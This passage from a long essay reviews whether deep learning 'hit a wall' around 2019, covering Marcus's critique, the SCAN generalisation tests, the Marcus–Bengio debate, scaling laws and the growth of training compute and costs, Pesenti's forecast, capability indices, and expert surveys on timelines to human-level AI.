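| It has no natural way to represent hierarchy | Language programs treated a sentence as a string of words, without clauses inside clauses |
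| It struggles with open-ended inference | A reader must distinguish "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary" |
| It is opaque | Nobody can say what most of a network's millions of connections do |
| It makes little use of prior knowledge | A program learned how towers of blocks fall from pixels, without Newton's laws |
| It does not distinguish causes from correlations | Taller children know more words, but only because they are older |
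| It assumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 flu season |
| Its answers are not fully trustworthy | A network took a parking sign covered in stickers for a refrigerator |
| It is hard to engineer with | A network that works in one setting comes with no guarantee for another |

Weak extrapolation directly explains the need for data, the poor transfer, the trouble with inference and changing conditions, and the strange mistakes. The objections about hierarchy, prior knowledge and causes concern things that could help a system extrapolate. Engineering is difficult partly because nobody can predict how a network will behave outside its training conditions. Opacity is the least related, since even a network that extrapolated perfectly might be impossible to understand.

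Nine of the ten headings in Marcus's paper include the words "thus far". He had good evidence that the networks of 2018 extrapolated badly, but much less evidence that later networks would too.

### The SCAN test

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) reported the best controlled test of the argument. In 1988 the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had pointed out that anyone who understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" also understands "jump twice". They thought neural networks, which learn by association, could not explain this ability.

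Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni invented a small language called SCAN, with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. The network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. The correct translation of "jump around right", for example, is to turn right and jump, four times in a row. Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent network, the type that most translation programs used before transformers. The best design for each test got these scores:

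| What was new in the test | Commands right |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on that command only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on that command only by itself | 1.2% |

The networks did well with "turn left" because the action of turning left also occurred in other commands, such as "walk left", whereas the action of jumping occurred only with the word "jump". Even with "turn left", the networks made some odd mistakes. One network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

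When Lake and Baroni included eight combinations with "jump" in the training data, the score on the remaining combinations rose to 38 per cent, and with 32 it reached 88 per cent. The networks could therefore generalise, but they needed many examples to do what a person can do without any. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes them as generalising in a "fuzzy, similarity-based way".

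Researchers soon found that the result depended on the network's design. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reported some success with carefully tuned networks. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), networks of the type used for images also did better, but their errors were not systematic, so they had not fully mastered the rules.

In October 2023 Lake and Baroni published a much better result in *Nature*. They used a standard transformer with no built-in rules and changed how they trained it. The network worked through a long series of exercises, each with a few instructions, their meanings and a new instruction to interpret. The words changed meaning between exercises, so the network had to combine the meanings it had just been given instead of relying on memory. On a test with nonsense words, people interpreted about 81 per cent of new instructions correctly, and the network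 did about as well. After similar training on SCAN, it handled combinations with a new verb almost perfectly but still failed on longer sequences.

This is strong evidence against the claim that an ordinary network cannot learn to combine words systematically. It does not refute Marcus's narrower claim about the networks of 2018, because the ability required special training and did not extend to longer commands.

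A language model had already managed the longer commands in a different way. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a model related to GPT-3 14 worked examples, some showing how to break a long command into shorter ones. The model got 99.7 per cent of the long commands right, compared with about 16 per cent when the examples did not show this. It wrote repeated actions in a shorthand borrowed from programming, which ordinary software expanded.

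### What the sceptics wanted to add

Other researchers shared Marcus's doubts but proposed different remedies. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wanted to combine deep learning with symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to variables. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) set out four steps: a hybrid design, a large store of abstract knowledge, the ability to reason with it, and "cognitive models", which keep track of people and things as they change. He had given GPT-2 a prompt in which six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, and it put the total at seventeen. A program that kept an explicit count would have calculated 6 − 2 + 3 = 7.

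Judea Pearl, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on probability and causation, thought that machines needed causal models. In *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash*, Han (2018) summarised Pearl's view as being that human-level AI could not emerge from learning machines that ignore causal relationships.

Marcus's example of height and vocabulary shows why. Suppose that half of a group of children are young and half are older. Ten per cent of the young children and 90 per cent of the older ones are tall, while 20 per cent of the young and 80 per cent of the older ones have large vocabularies. Among children of the same age, height makes no difference to vocabulary. Then

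P(large vocabulary | tall) = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74.

If a drug made all the children tall, the proportion with large vocabularies would still be

P(large vocabulary | do(tall)) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50.

Pearl's symbol "do" marks a deliberate change. A network that learns to predict vocabulary from height will produce 0.74. More data of the same kind cannot get it to 0.50, the figure for deliberately changing height, because calculating that figure requires knowing that age affects both height and vocabulary.

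Yoshua Bengio wanted to extend deep learning itself. On 11 December 2019 he gave a lecture called "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning" at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He took the terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *A Survey on Neural-symbolic Learning Systems* (2021) describes System 1 as fast and intuitive, and System 2 as slow, deliberate and logical. Bengio thought deep learning had mostly achieved System 1 and could achieve System 2.

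One of his group's methods used changes in the data to discover causes. Suppose that *A* causes *B*, and that each has ten possible values. A network can represent the two as P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*) or as P(*B*) × P(*A* | *B*). If something changes how often each value of *A* occurs, a network using the first version needs to relearn only P(*A*), which has nine independent numbers. With the second version, it must relearn both parts, which have 99. The network therefore adapts faster when its version follows the true direction of cause, and it can use that difference in speed to infer the direction. Marcus was sympathetic to this work but doubted that it would be enough.

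Geoffrey Hinton had done much to popularize back-propagation, but in 2017 he told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of it. Marcus reported that Hinton worried about its dependence on labelled data and thought researchers would probably have to invent entirely new methods. According to Han, Hinton, LeCun and Bengio agreed at a conference in Montreal that October that deep learning research was no longer advancing quickly.

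Language models soon reduced the need for labels, but they still used back-propagation. Hinton had identified a real problem but was wrong about what would solve it. By 2023 he thought that what happens in these systems might be better than what happens in the brain.

Rodney Brooks also expected, in January 2018, that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers about it. In January 2023 he thought it might be a combination of networks and symbols, but a year later he decided that it had arrived as large language models. His dates were good, but large language models are deep networks, so they are hardly "beyond deep learning".

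### The Montreal debate and the replies to Marcus

Marcus and Bengio debated at Bengio's institute in Montreal on 23 December 2019, less than three weeks before the BBC's article. Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020) quotes Marcus describing the question as whether big data and deep learning alone were enough to reach AGI.

Bengio and Marcus agreed on a good deal. Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, reported that they agreed on hybrid systems, which combine deep learning with other methods, but differed over terminology and history. *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a broad agreement that new systems should handle abstract concepts and reason soundly. Bengio talked about letting networks pass variables by name, a standard technique in symbolic programming, and Marcus took this as a sign that the two camps were growing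 closer.

Marcus and Bengio disagreed about how to build such a system. *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022) quotes Marcus as saying "expecting a monolithic architecture to handle abstraction and reasoning is unrealistic". Bengio replied that a system could reason in sequence "while staying in a deep learning framework". The organisers' page, *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, lists five written replies published between 26 December and 1 January, several of them about what "deep learning" means.

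Kahneman joined a conference discussion with Bengio, Hinton and LeCun in February 2020. According to *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020), he thought that deep learning needed a symbolic System 2 on top of it, which was closer to Marcus's view than to Bengio's. *Deep Algorithmic Question Answering* (2021) notes that Bengio, Hinton and LeCun all acknowledged in 2021 that deep learning could not yet reason and plan deliberately. They agreed with much of Marcus's account of the problem but rejected his solution.

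Marcus had received more hostile replies in 2018. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, called the paper disappointing and complained that it barely discussed successes such as translation. He said networks translated better than any symbolic system had, which was a strong point against expecting symbols to help with language.

LeCun's reply that November appears in The Next Web's *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter* (2018). He accepted that something was missing, since deep learning existed and AGI did not, but insisted that deep learning would be part of the solution, which Marcus had never denied. LeCun defined deep learning as "gradient-based learning of non-linear functions", a definition broad enough that it could include many hybrids.

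Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the most influential case for the other side in "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay published in March 2019. He argued that researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech and vision. This helped for a while, he wrote, but general methods that could use more and more computing eventually did better. He named search and learning as the two methods that seemed to keep improving with more computing.

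Marcus answered that Sutton's examples came from closed tasks such as games and speech recognition, while common sense is open-ended. He also counted AlphaGo as a hybrid because it combined neural networks with symbolic search. The two men were partly arguing about different things. Sutton objected to building in human knowledge, not to general search, so AlphaGo is consistent with both positions.

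Brooks replied to Sutton within a week, arguing that deep learning also relied heavily on human ingenuity because people designed the networks and prepared the data. His point was fair for 2019, though engineers who design one network for many tasks build in much less of their own knowledge than engineers who write rules for each task.

### How the ten objections have fared

Later systems have overcome much of the first two objections. In 2020 OpenAI told GPT-3 that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and the model used the verb sensibly in a new sentence. Marcus had used the made-up word "schmister" to illustrate a similar ability, learning a word from its definition. In 2018 he saw no advance towards open-ended inference in training where the data supply their own answers, such as predicting the next frame of a film. OpenAI used the same kind of training for GPT-3, with text.

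He was right that such systems would still need enormous amounts of data. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model in 2024 on about 15 trillion words and parts of words, while a child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13. A language model can learn a new word from one sentence, but only after training on roughly 100,000 times as much language as a child hears.

The objection about hierarchy was weakening before the Montreal debate. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning at Stanford found they could recover much of a sentence's grammatical tree from BERT's internal numbers, although nobody had taught BERT grammar.

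Open-ended inference has improved greatly. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language, without formal proof software. Official graders scored Google's proofs, and former medallists recruited by OpenAI scored OpenAI's. It is hard to see how a system could write such proofs merely by interpolating between similar answers, unless "interpolation" covers nearly any use of past learning.

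Some later critics were less cautious than Marcus. Seven months after GPT-3 appeared, Tsimenidis (2020) wrote in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* that progress resembled a curve reaching a plateau, and said of networks' extrapolation that "their failure is absolute". In the year ChatGPT came out, Świechowski (2022) wrote in *Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence* that nobody had achieved transfer across many really diverse tasks.

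Tests of whether language models can identify causes have given mixed results. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of quantities, such as altitude and temperature, and it correctly identified the cause in 97 per cent of them. Zhijing Jin and colleagues replaced the familiar names with letters and described only which quantities were correlated. The 17 language models they tested did little better than guessing. GPT-4 may therefore have drawn on causal facts that people had written down, which is useful but falls short of what Pearl wanted. Neither test covered the reasoning models that came later.

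A model's connections still stay fixed after training until its developers update it, so it needs a search tool to find out about recent events. The search tool is a practical answer to Marcus's objection about a changing world, but it is outside the network. Trust also remains a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3, without a search tool, gave false answers to 33 per cent of a set of questions about people, twice the rate of its predecessor o1.

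Opacity has changed less than most of the others. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One set of connections estimated the size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. They said their methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

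In June 2025 researchers at Apple tested extrapolation more directly. They gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small stacks, but their accuracy fell to zero as the stacks grew, even when the researchers gave them the procedure for solving the puzzle.

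Small errors that add up over a long task, as they did for OpenAI's robot hand, can explain part of the fall. Ten discs require 1,023 moves, so a model that got each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would finish only about 36 per cent of its attempts (0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36). In a reply, the researcher Alex Lawsen pointed out that the longest answers exceeded the models' output limits, and that the same models could write a short program to solve 15 discs. A program is a set of operations on variables, which Marcus had said were missing.

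### Whether tools refute Marcus or support him

Marcus regards the spread of such tools as a victory. In his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argues that networks learn well but generalise poorly, while symbolic systems do the reverse. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 could both write and run code, which he counted as combining the two approaches.

Marcus's favourite recent example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Its language model reads a request and outputs a command to use a tool, for instance to search files or run a program. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the cycle repeats until the job is done. On 12 May 2026, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code in the product and called it "categorically *not* a victory for pure LLMs" (large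 language models). Two weeks later, Marcus (2026) described the use of such tools as "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years.

Marcus had already asked in 2018 for deep learning to be "one tool among many" and recommended combining it with symbolic systems. A sceptic might still say that he has weakened his claim until it can hardly be false. All software manipulates symbols, so any language model in a finished product would count as part of a hybrid. The number of lines of code is weak evidence, because programs also need code for things like displaying text and checking permissions.

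Marcus is less convincing about what the symbols do. He expected networks to handle perception and symbols to supply abstraction and reasoning. In Claude Code, the symbolic part carries out exact steps, while the network interprets the request, decides which tool to use, writes new programs and judges the results. The network therefore does much of the work that he expected it to need symbols for.

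Testing the same model with and without tools gives a better idea of how much the tools contribute. OpenAI reported that o4-mini, a smaller relative of o3, scored 92.7 per cent on a 2025 mathematics contest without tools and 99.5 per cent when it could run code. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, xAI reported 25.4 per cent for Grok 4 without tools and 38.6 per cent with them. Tools helped substantially, especially on the second test, but part of that gain may have come from looking up facts. Both models could also do a lot without tools, which fits Bengio's position in 2019 better than Marcus's.

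Marcus does not think the hybrids of 2026 are complete. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he wrote that the first of his four steps had "already come to pass" and that the other three would follow in time. He also called the symbolic part of Claude Code "a mess". In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he discussed a hybrid that used nearly 100 times less energy than the language-model approach it was compared with, but acknowledged that its developers had built it for a specific purpose and that combining networks with symbols was only a starting point.

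Sutton has also become a critic of language models. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said they imitate what people have written instead of learning from the results of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. He therefore wants less human knowledge in AI, the opposite of what Marcus wants.

LeCun told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that large language models were a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence. He had left Meta to start a company that builds "world models", networks that learn to predict how a situation will change and use those predictions to plan. He and Marcus now agree that making language models larger will not be enough. But if LeCun's networks learn to reason and plan without built-in symbols, that will be evidence against Marcus's proposal to build them in.

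## The prediction that rising computing costs would stop progress

Marcus thought deep learning lacked essential abilities, while Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, expected money to be the obstacle. In a December 2019 interview in Wired (Knight, 2019), Pesenti said that the cost of the top experiments was rising tenfold every year. He said an experiment might now cost seven figures, but the cost would never reach nine or ten figures because "nobody can afford that". He expected the field to "hit the wall" at some point, and thought that in many ways it already had.

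In the longer version of his answer that Fudzilla (2019) printed, he acknowledged "an advantage to scaling", which meant using a larger network, more data and more computing power to improve a system. He concluded that researchers would have to get more out of the computing power they already had.

### How fast computing was growing

The tenfold figure seems to have come from OpenAI. According to VentureBeat (2019), Pesenti cited OpenAI's analysis when he used the figure in July 2019, and he applied it to the amount of computing, not its cost. The two differ because chips get cheaper. He also made a milder forecast that summer that companies would keep using more computing and benefiting from it, but at a slower pace.

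OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated how many arithmetic operations went into training the largest systems, from the image network AlexNet in 2012 to the Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The number had doubled every 3.4 months. In a year that makes

2^(12/3.4) ≈ 11.5,

or roughly tenfold. The total increase was about 300,000-fold, which is 18.2 doublings, or just over five years at that rate. Moore's law, the old rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, would have given only a sevenfold increase.

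If costs had risen tenfold a year from $5m in 2019, the largest experiment would have cost $500m in 2021, $50bn in 2023 and $5 trillion in 2025, which nobody could have paid. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) raised the same problem within two months of OpenAI's analysis.

OpenAI agreed that cost would eventually limit the trend but thought it could last several more years. Its *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* noted that the hardware for the largest training runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies also used most of their neural-network computing to run finished systems, so they could afford many more chips for training.

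The trend had probably broken before Pesenti spoke. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) reported that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much computing as the famous network of 2012. That is only twice OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, whereas growth at OpenAI's rate would have produced at least a 200-fold increase since October 2017. Such estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or three, but not by a factor of 100. Pesenti was therefore right that tenfold growth could not last. He also claimed that nobody would pay for a nine-figure experiment and that progress would stop as a result, but those claims were more doubtful.

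### What a tenfold increase buys

Researchers at Baidu had already measured how much larger systems improved. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on larger and larger shares of the same data in translation, word prediction, image recognition and speech recognition. The work took about 50 years of processor time. In all four areas, the error *ε* followed a power law in the number of training examples *m*:

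*ε*(*m*) = *α* · *m*^(−*β*).

Here *α* is a constant for the task and *β* sets how quickly the error falls. To halve the error, a developer needs 2^(1/*β*) times as much data. For speech recognition *β* was about 0.30, so halving the error took about ten times as much data. For word prediction *β* was about 0.066, so it took nearly 40,000 times as much. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper.

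In January 2020, the month of the BBC's article, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended this to computing. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion connections and found that

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050.

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the word or part of a word that actually comes next. *C* is the computing used in training, in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. *C*₀ is a constant fitted to the results, about 310 million petaflop/s-days. The law assumes that the developer has plenty of text and chooses the best network size for the computing available.

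The formula gives these values. The last column is e^(−*L*), the typical probability that the model gives to the right continuation:

| Computing (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9.4% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 18.7% |

Each tenfold increase in computing cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing.

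These results could support either optimism or pessimism. The gains were predictable and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of them levelling off, but they also wrote of "diminishing returns". If the model in the top row costs $1,000 to train, the one in the bottom row costs $10m. Moving from the first row to the second then costs an extra $9,000 and lowers the loss by 0.29, while moving from the fourth to the fifth costs an extra $9m and lowers it by 0.20.

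Deciding between them requires knowing how much a lower loss is worth, and the formula does not give that. An 11 per cent cut is worth a lot if it lets the model do a job that people will pay for, and very little if it only makes the model better at guessing the next word of a news article. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that smooth improvement in the loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do. Four months later, GPT-3 was good evidence for the optimists, since it could do many tasks from a few examples.

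The power law could not continue indefinitely, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual correction, which adds a floor *L*∞ that no amount of computing can lower:

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *A* · *C*^(−*α*).

The scaling law describes the range that researchers have measured and isn't guaranteed to hold beyond it. Kaplan and colleagues expected their version to fail at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. Their recipe put most of any extra computing into a larger network and only doubled the text for every tenfold increase in computing, so the models would eventually have too little text to learn from.

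In 2022 DeepMind trained a model, Chinchilla, that performed better than its earlier model Gopher with about the same amount of computing. Chinchilla had a quarter as many connections but learned from more than four times as much text. A year later OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing. The formula it used included a minimum loss that more computing could not reduce.

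### A forecast of $100bn for one benchmark

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues supported Pesenti's side with data. They collected 1,058 papers and compared the errors of published systems with the amount of computing those systems used.

In theory, making a statistical model *k* times more accurate takes at least *k*² times as much data. Deep networks usually have more connections than training examples, so the network must also grow by a factor of *k*². The computing needed for training depends on the product of network size and data, so it grows by at least *k*⁴. A tenfold improvement would therefore take at least 10,000 times as much computing, as Thompson and his co-authors later wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*.

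Practice looked worse. On ImageNet, computing had risen with about the ninth power of performance, and the plausible range ran from the seventh power to nearly the fourteenth. With a ninth power, halving the error takes 512 times as much computing, instead of the 16 times that theory allows. Thompson and colleagues then estimated what it would cost to reach certain targets with the hardware of 2020:

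| Test | Best error in 2020 | Target | Cost if computing follows a power law | Cost if it grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (first guess) | 11.5% | 5% | $100bn | $10¹⁹ |
| SQuAD (questions about paragraphs) | 4.6% | 2% | $10m | $10¹⁵ |
| MS COCO (locating objects in pictures) | 46.7% | 30% | $10¹⁵ | $10²¹ |

The two kinds of curve fitted the past about equally well, yet their predictions differ by a factor of a million or more. Even the $100bn figure is uncertain, because it assumes that the ImageNet target would require 100,000 times as much computing, which corresponds to roughly a fourteenth power. Thompson and colleagues got that steeper exponent from a cruder measure, based on the number of processors and the hours they ran. The ninth power gives (11.5/5)⁹ ≈ 1,800 times as much, or about $2bn.

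Kaplan and colleagues had varied the size of one type of network under controlled conditions. Thompson and colleagues compared networks that different teams had built for different purposes, some of them wastefully, so their slope reflects more than the effect of computing. They did not expect anyone to spend these sums, and concluded that deep learning would either become far more efficient or stagnate.

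ImageNet results can no longer show whether the prediction was correct, because too many of the dataset's labels are wrong. The later article in IEEE Spectrum extrapolated from recent progress that the error rate would fall to 5 per cent by 2025. Google's CoCa had reached 9 per cent in 2022.

### What companies paid

Lambda, a company that rents out processors, estimated that training GPT-3 in 2020 would have cost about $4.6m at the lowest cloud prices. In 2023 Sam Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100m, which exceeded Pesenti's limit, though he did not say what the figure included.

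Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing and spending in AI, made a more careful estimate of $490m for training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. This covers the power and the share of the hardware's useful life that the training used. According to Epoch AI, the training took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or nearly 6 million petaflop/s-days. This is roughly 1,600 times as much computing as GPT-3 took, and far beyond the point where Kaplan and colleagues had expected their law to fail.

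In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the record cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4. Epoch must therefore put GPT-4's cost at around $50m, half of what Altman implied, probably because it counts only the final run.

It is less certain that any single training run has cost $1bn. Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would pass that figure by 2027 if costs kept rising at the same rate. Whole research programmes passed it long ago. OpenAI spent $5bn on computing for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only 9.6 per cent of that, or about $480m. Most of the rest paid for experiments and for models that OpenAI did not release. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10bn a quarter on computing and infrastructure, including what it needs to serve customers, compared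 with $433m in the whole of 2023 (Epoch AI, *The finances of AI*).

Costs rose more slowly than Pesenti had said. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in computing for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020 and the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold. Cheaper chips account for most of the difference, because each dollar has bought about 49 per cent more performance every year since 2023, and 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2. But slower growth only delays the point at which training becomes unaffordable. Costs rise from seven figures to nine in two years at tenfold a year, and in less than four years at 3.5-fold.

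Pesenti was mainly wrong about how much companies would be willing to pay. In 2019 a language model earned almost nothing by itself, so spending $100m on an experiment looked absurd. By May 2026, Epoch estimated that Anthropic was bringing in about $14m in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5m, more than any other technology company on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies.

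### Whether the wall has only moved

Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, which is about OpenAI's 2018 figure for the world's entire hardware budget. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38bn to build. In June 2026 Epoch calculated that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course to spend more on such investments by the third quarter than their combined businesses brought in as cash. Companies can borrow only a limited amount to cover the gap.

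Chip supply and the useful length of a training run also limit growth. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while the computing used in the largest training runs is growing fivefold. If both trends continued, the largest runs would double their share of the world's AI chips every year. About a third of the growth in training computing has come from running the chips for longer. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because newer chips and methods would overtake them, and expects developers to reach that length around 2027.

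Epoch estimates that Grok 4 cost nearly five times the $100m that Pesenti thought nobody could afford, and the field improved a great deal as costs rose to that level. His argument may still hold at some higher sum, though in August 2026 Epoch examined Anthropic's building plans and judged that a lack of money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

### More from the same computing

Pesenti's advice to get more out of existing computing was good, and researchers were already doing it. In 2020 OpenAI calculated that a transformer could match a translation system three years older while using 61 times less computing to train, so the computing needed had halved about every six months. A year after AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero reached the same level with an eighth of the computing. The computing needed to reach one standard of accuracy on ImageNet halved every 17 months.

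Later gains made good models much cheaper to train and use. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6m, excluding earlier research and experiments. That was close to the estimate for GPT-3, a far less capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, judging by company comments that Epoch AI collected. The price of using a model of a given ability fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI.

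Thompson and colleagues had said that deep learning would have to become more efficient or stagnate. It did become more efficient, but companies used the savings to train better models with the same methods, and they still spent more each year.

### How far general ability rose

No single test covers the years from 2019 to 2026, because models reached the top of most of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks. It assumes that a model with capability *c* scores

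1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*c* − *d*)))

on a benchmark of difficulty *d*, where *a* is how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models can then appear on the same scale even if they took different tests, as long as other models link them.

On this scale, GPT-4 scored about 126 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. *Trends in AI* reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it takes about 21 months to rise by 24 points, the approximate gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

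METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses a measure that is easier to interpret. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task takes them if a model can complete it half of the time. This time horizon was a few seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. It doubled about every six and a half months over the whole period, and every 89 days since 2024 according to METR's January 2026 analysis.

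Neither measure shows a plateau in capability after 2019, but both have limits. The ECI can only reflect what its benchmarks test, and companies work hard to improve their scores on benchmarks. A model with a time horizon of 12 hours fails half of the tasks of that length. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can usually check. Few of them are very long, so METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable.

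Epoch AI found a gap between models' performance on benchmarks and their performance on real work. In November 2026, it gave six models some of its own staff's tasks, and *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index.

### Scaling or new training methods

Rich Sutton argued in 2019 that methods able to use more computing eventually outperform others, and what has happened since mostly supports him. But better methods also contributed. In 2024 researchers working with Epoch estimated that they halved the computing needed for a given loss about every eight months, which is equivalent to multiplying the computing by 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 each year. Together with the fivefold annual growth in actual computing, this means effective computing grew about 14-fold a year. On a logarithmic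 scale, which suits a power law, actual computing supplied about three fifths of that growth and better methods the rest.

That estimate covers only text prediction, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of these models in September 2024. Since then, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among models without this reinforcement learning has risen by only 6.

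The new method probably contributed fewer than the 8 of 14 points implied by the comparison. Companies moved their best people and much of their computing to reasoning models, and other models might have improved faster with more attention. Reasoning also uses a lot of computing. xAI indicated that the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 took about as much computing as its earlier training on text, and a reasoning model does more work on every answer.

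The new method therefore gave companies another way to use more computing to improve their models, at a time when some researchers thought the older one was yielding less. A larger GPT-3 trained the same way would probably not have scored well on ARC, given how badly GPT-4o did. But nobody with a 2019 budget could have trained a language model good enough for reinforcement learning to turn it into o3. After leaving Meta, Pesenti spoke enthusiastically about language models in Weights & Biases' *Jerome Pesenti — Large Language Models, PyTorch, and Meta*, though he still disliked the term AGI.

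## Whether researchers and investors lost confidence: surveys and spending

In 2019 Jerome Pesenti expected rising costs to stop progress, while Sam Altman expected larger models to continue it. Surveys give a better idea of what most researchers believed. Since 2016 the main surveys have asked about high-level or human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task, or almost every economically relevant one, better than human workers.

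*AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), which the Californian research group AI Impacts updated until 2024, lists 20 surveys about human-level AI. In the oldest, from 1972, Donald Michie questioned 67 computer scientists working in or near AI. Fewer than a third expected human-level AI within 20 years, and the median answer was 50 years. So shortly before the first AI winter, most researchers were much more cautious than Herbert Simon had been in 1965.

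### Ten years of surveys

Most later surveys asked for the year by which there would be a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI. These are the median answers from 2009 to 2019:

| Survey | Respondents | Meaning of human-level AI | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Passing the Turing test, a test of human-like conversation | 2040 |
| 2011 | 35 people at a conference on the effects of AGI | "Human-level machine intelligence", with no further definition | 2050 |
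| 2011–12 | 37 people, about half of them working on AGI | Roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2035 |
| 2012 | 72 people at AGI conferences | Doing most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2012 | 43 people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | The same | 2048 |
| 2013 | 29 leading AI researchers | The same | 2050 |
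| 2013 | 26 members of the Greek AI association | The same | 2050 |
| 2016 | 352 authors of machine-learning papers | Doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| 2017 | 200 AI experts and 101 robotics experts | Almost the same as in 2016 | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) |
| 2018 | 164 researchers from three AI conferences | Doing 99% of human tasks | 2074 |
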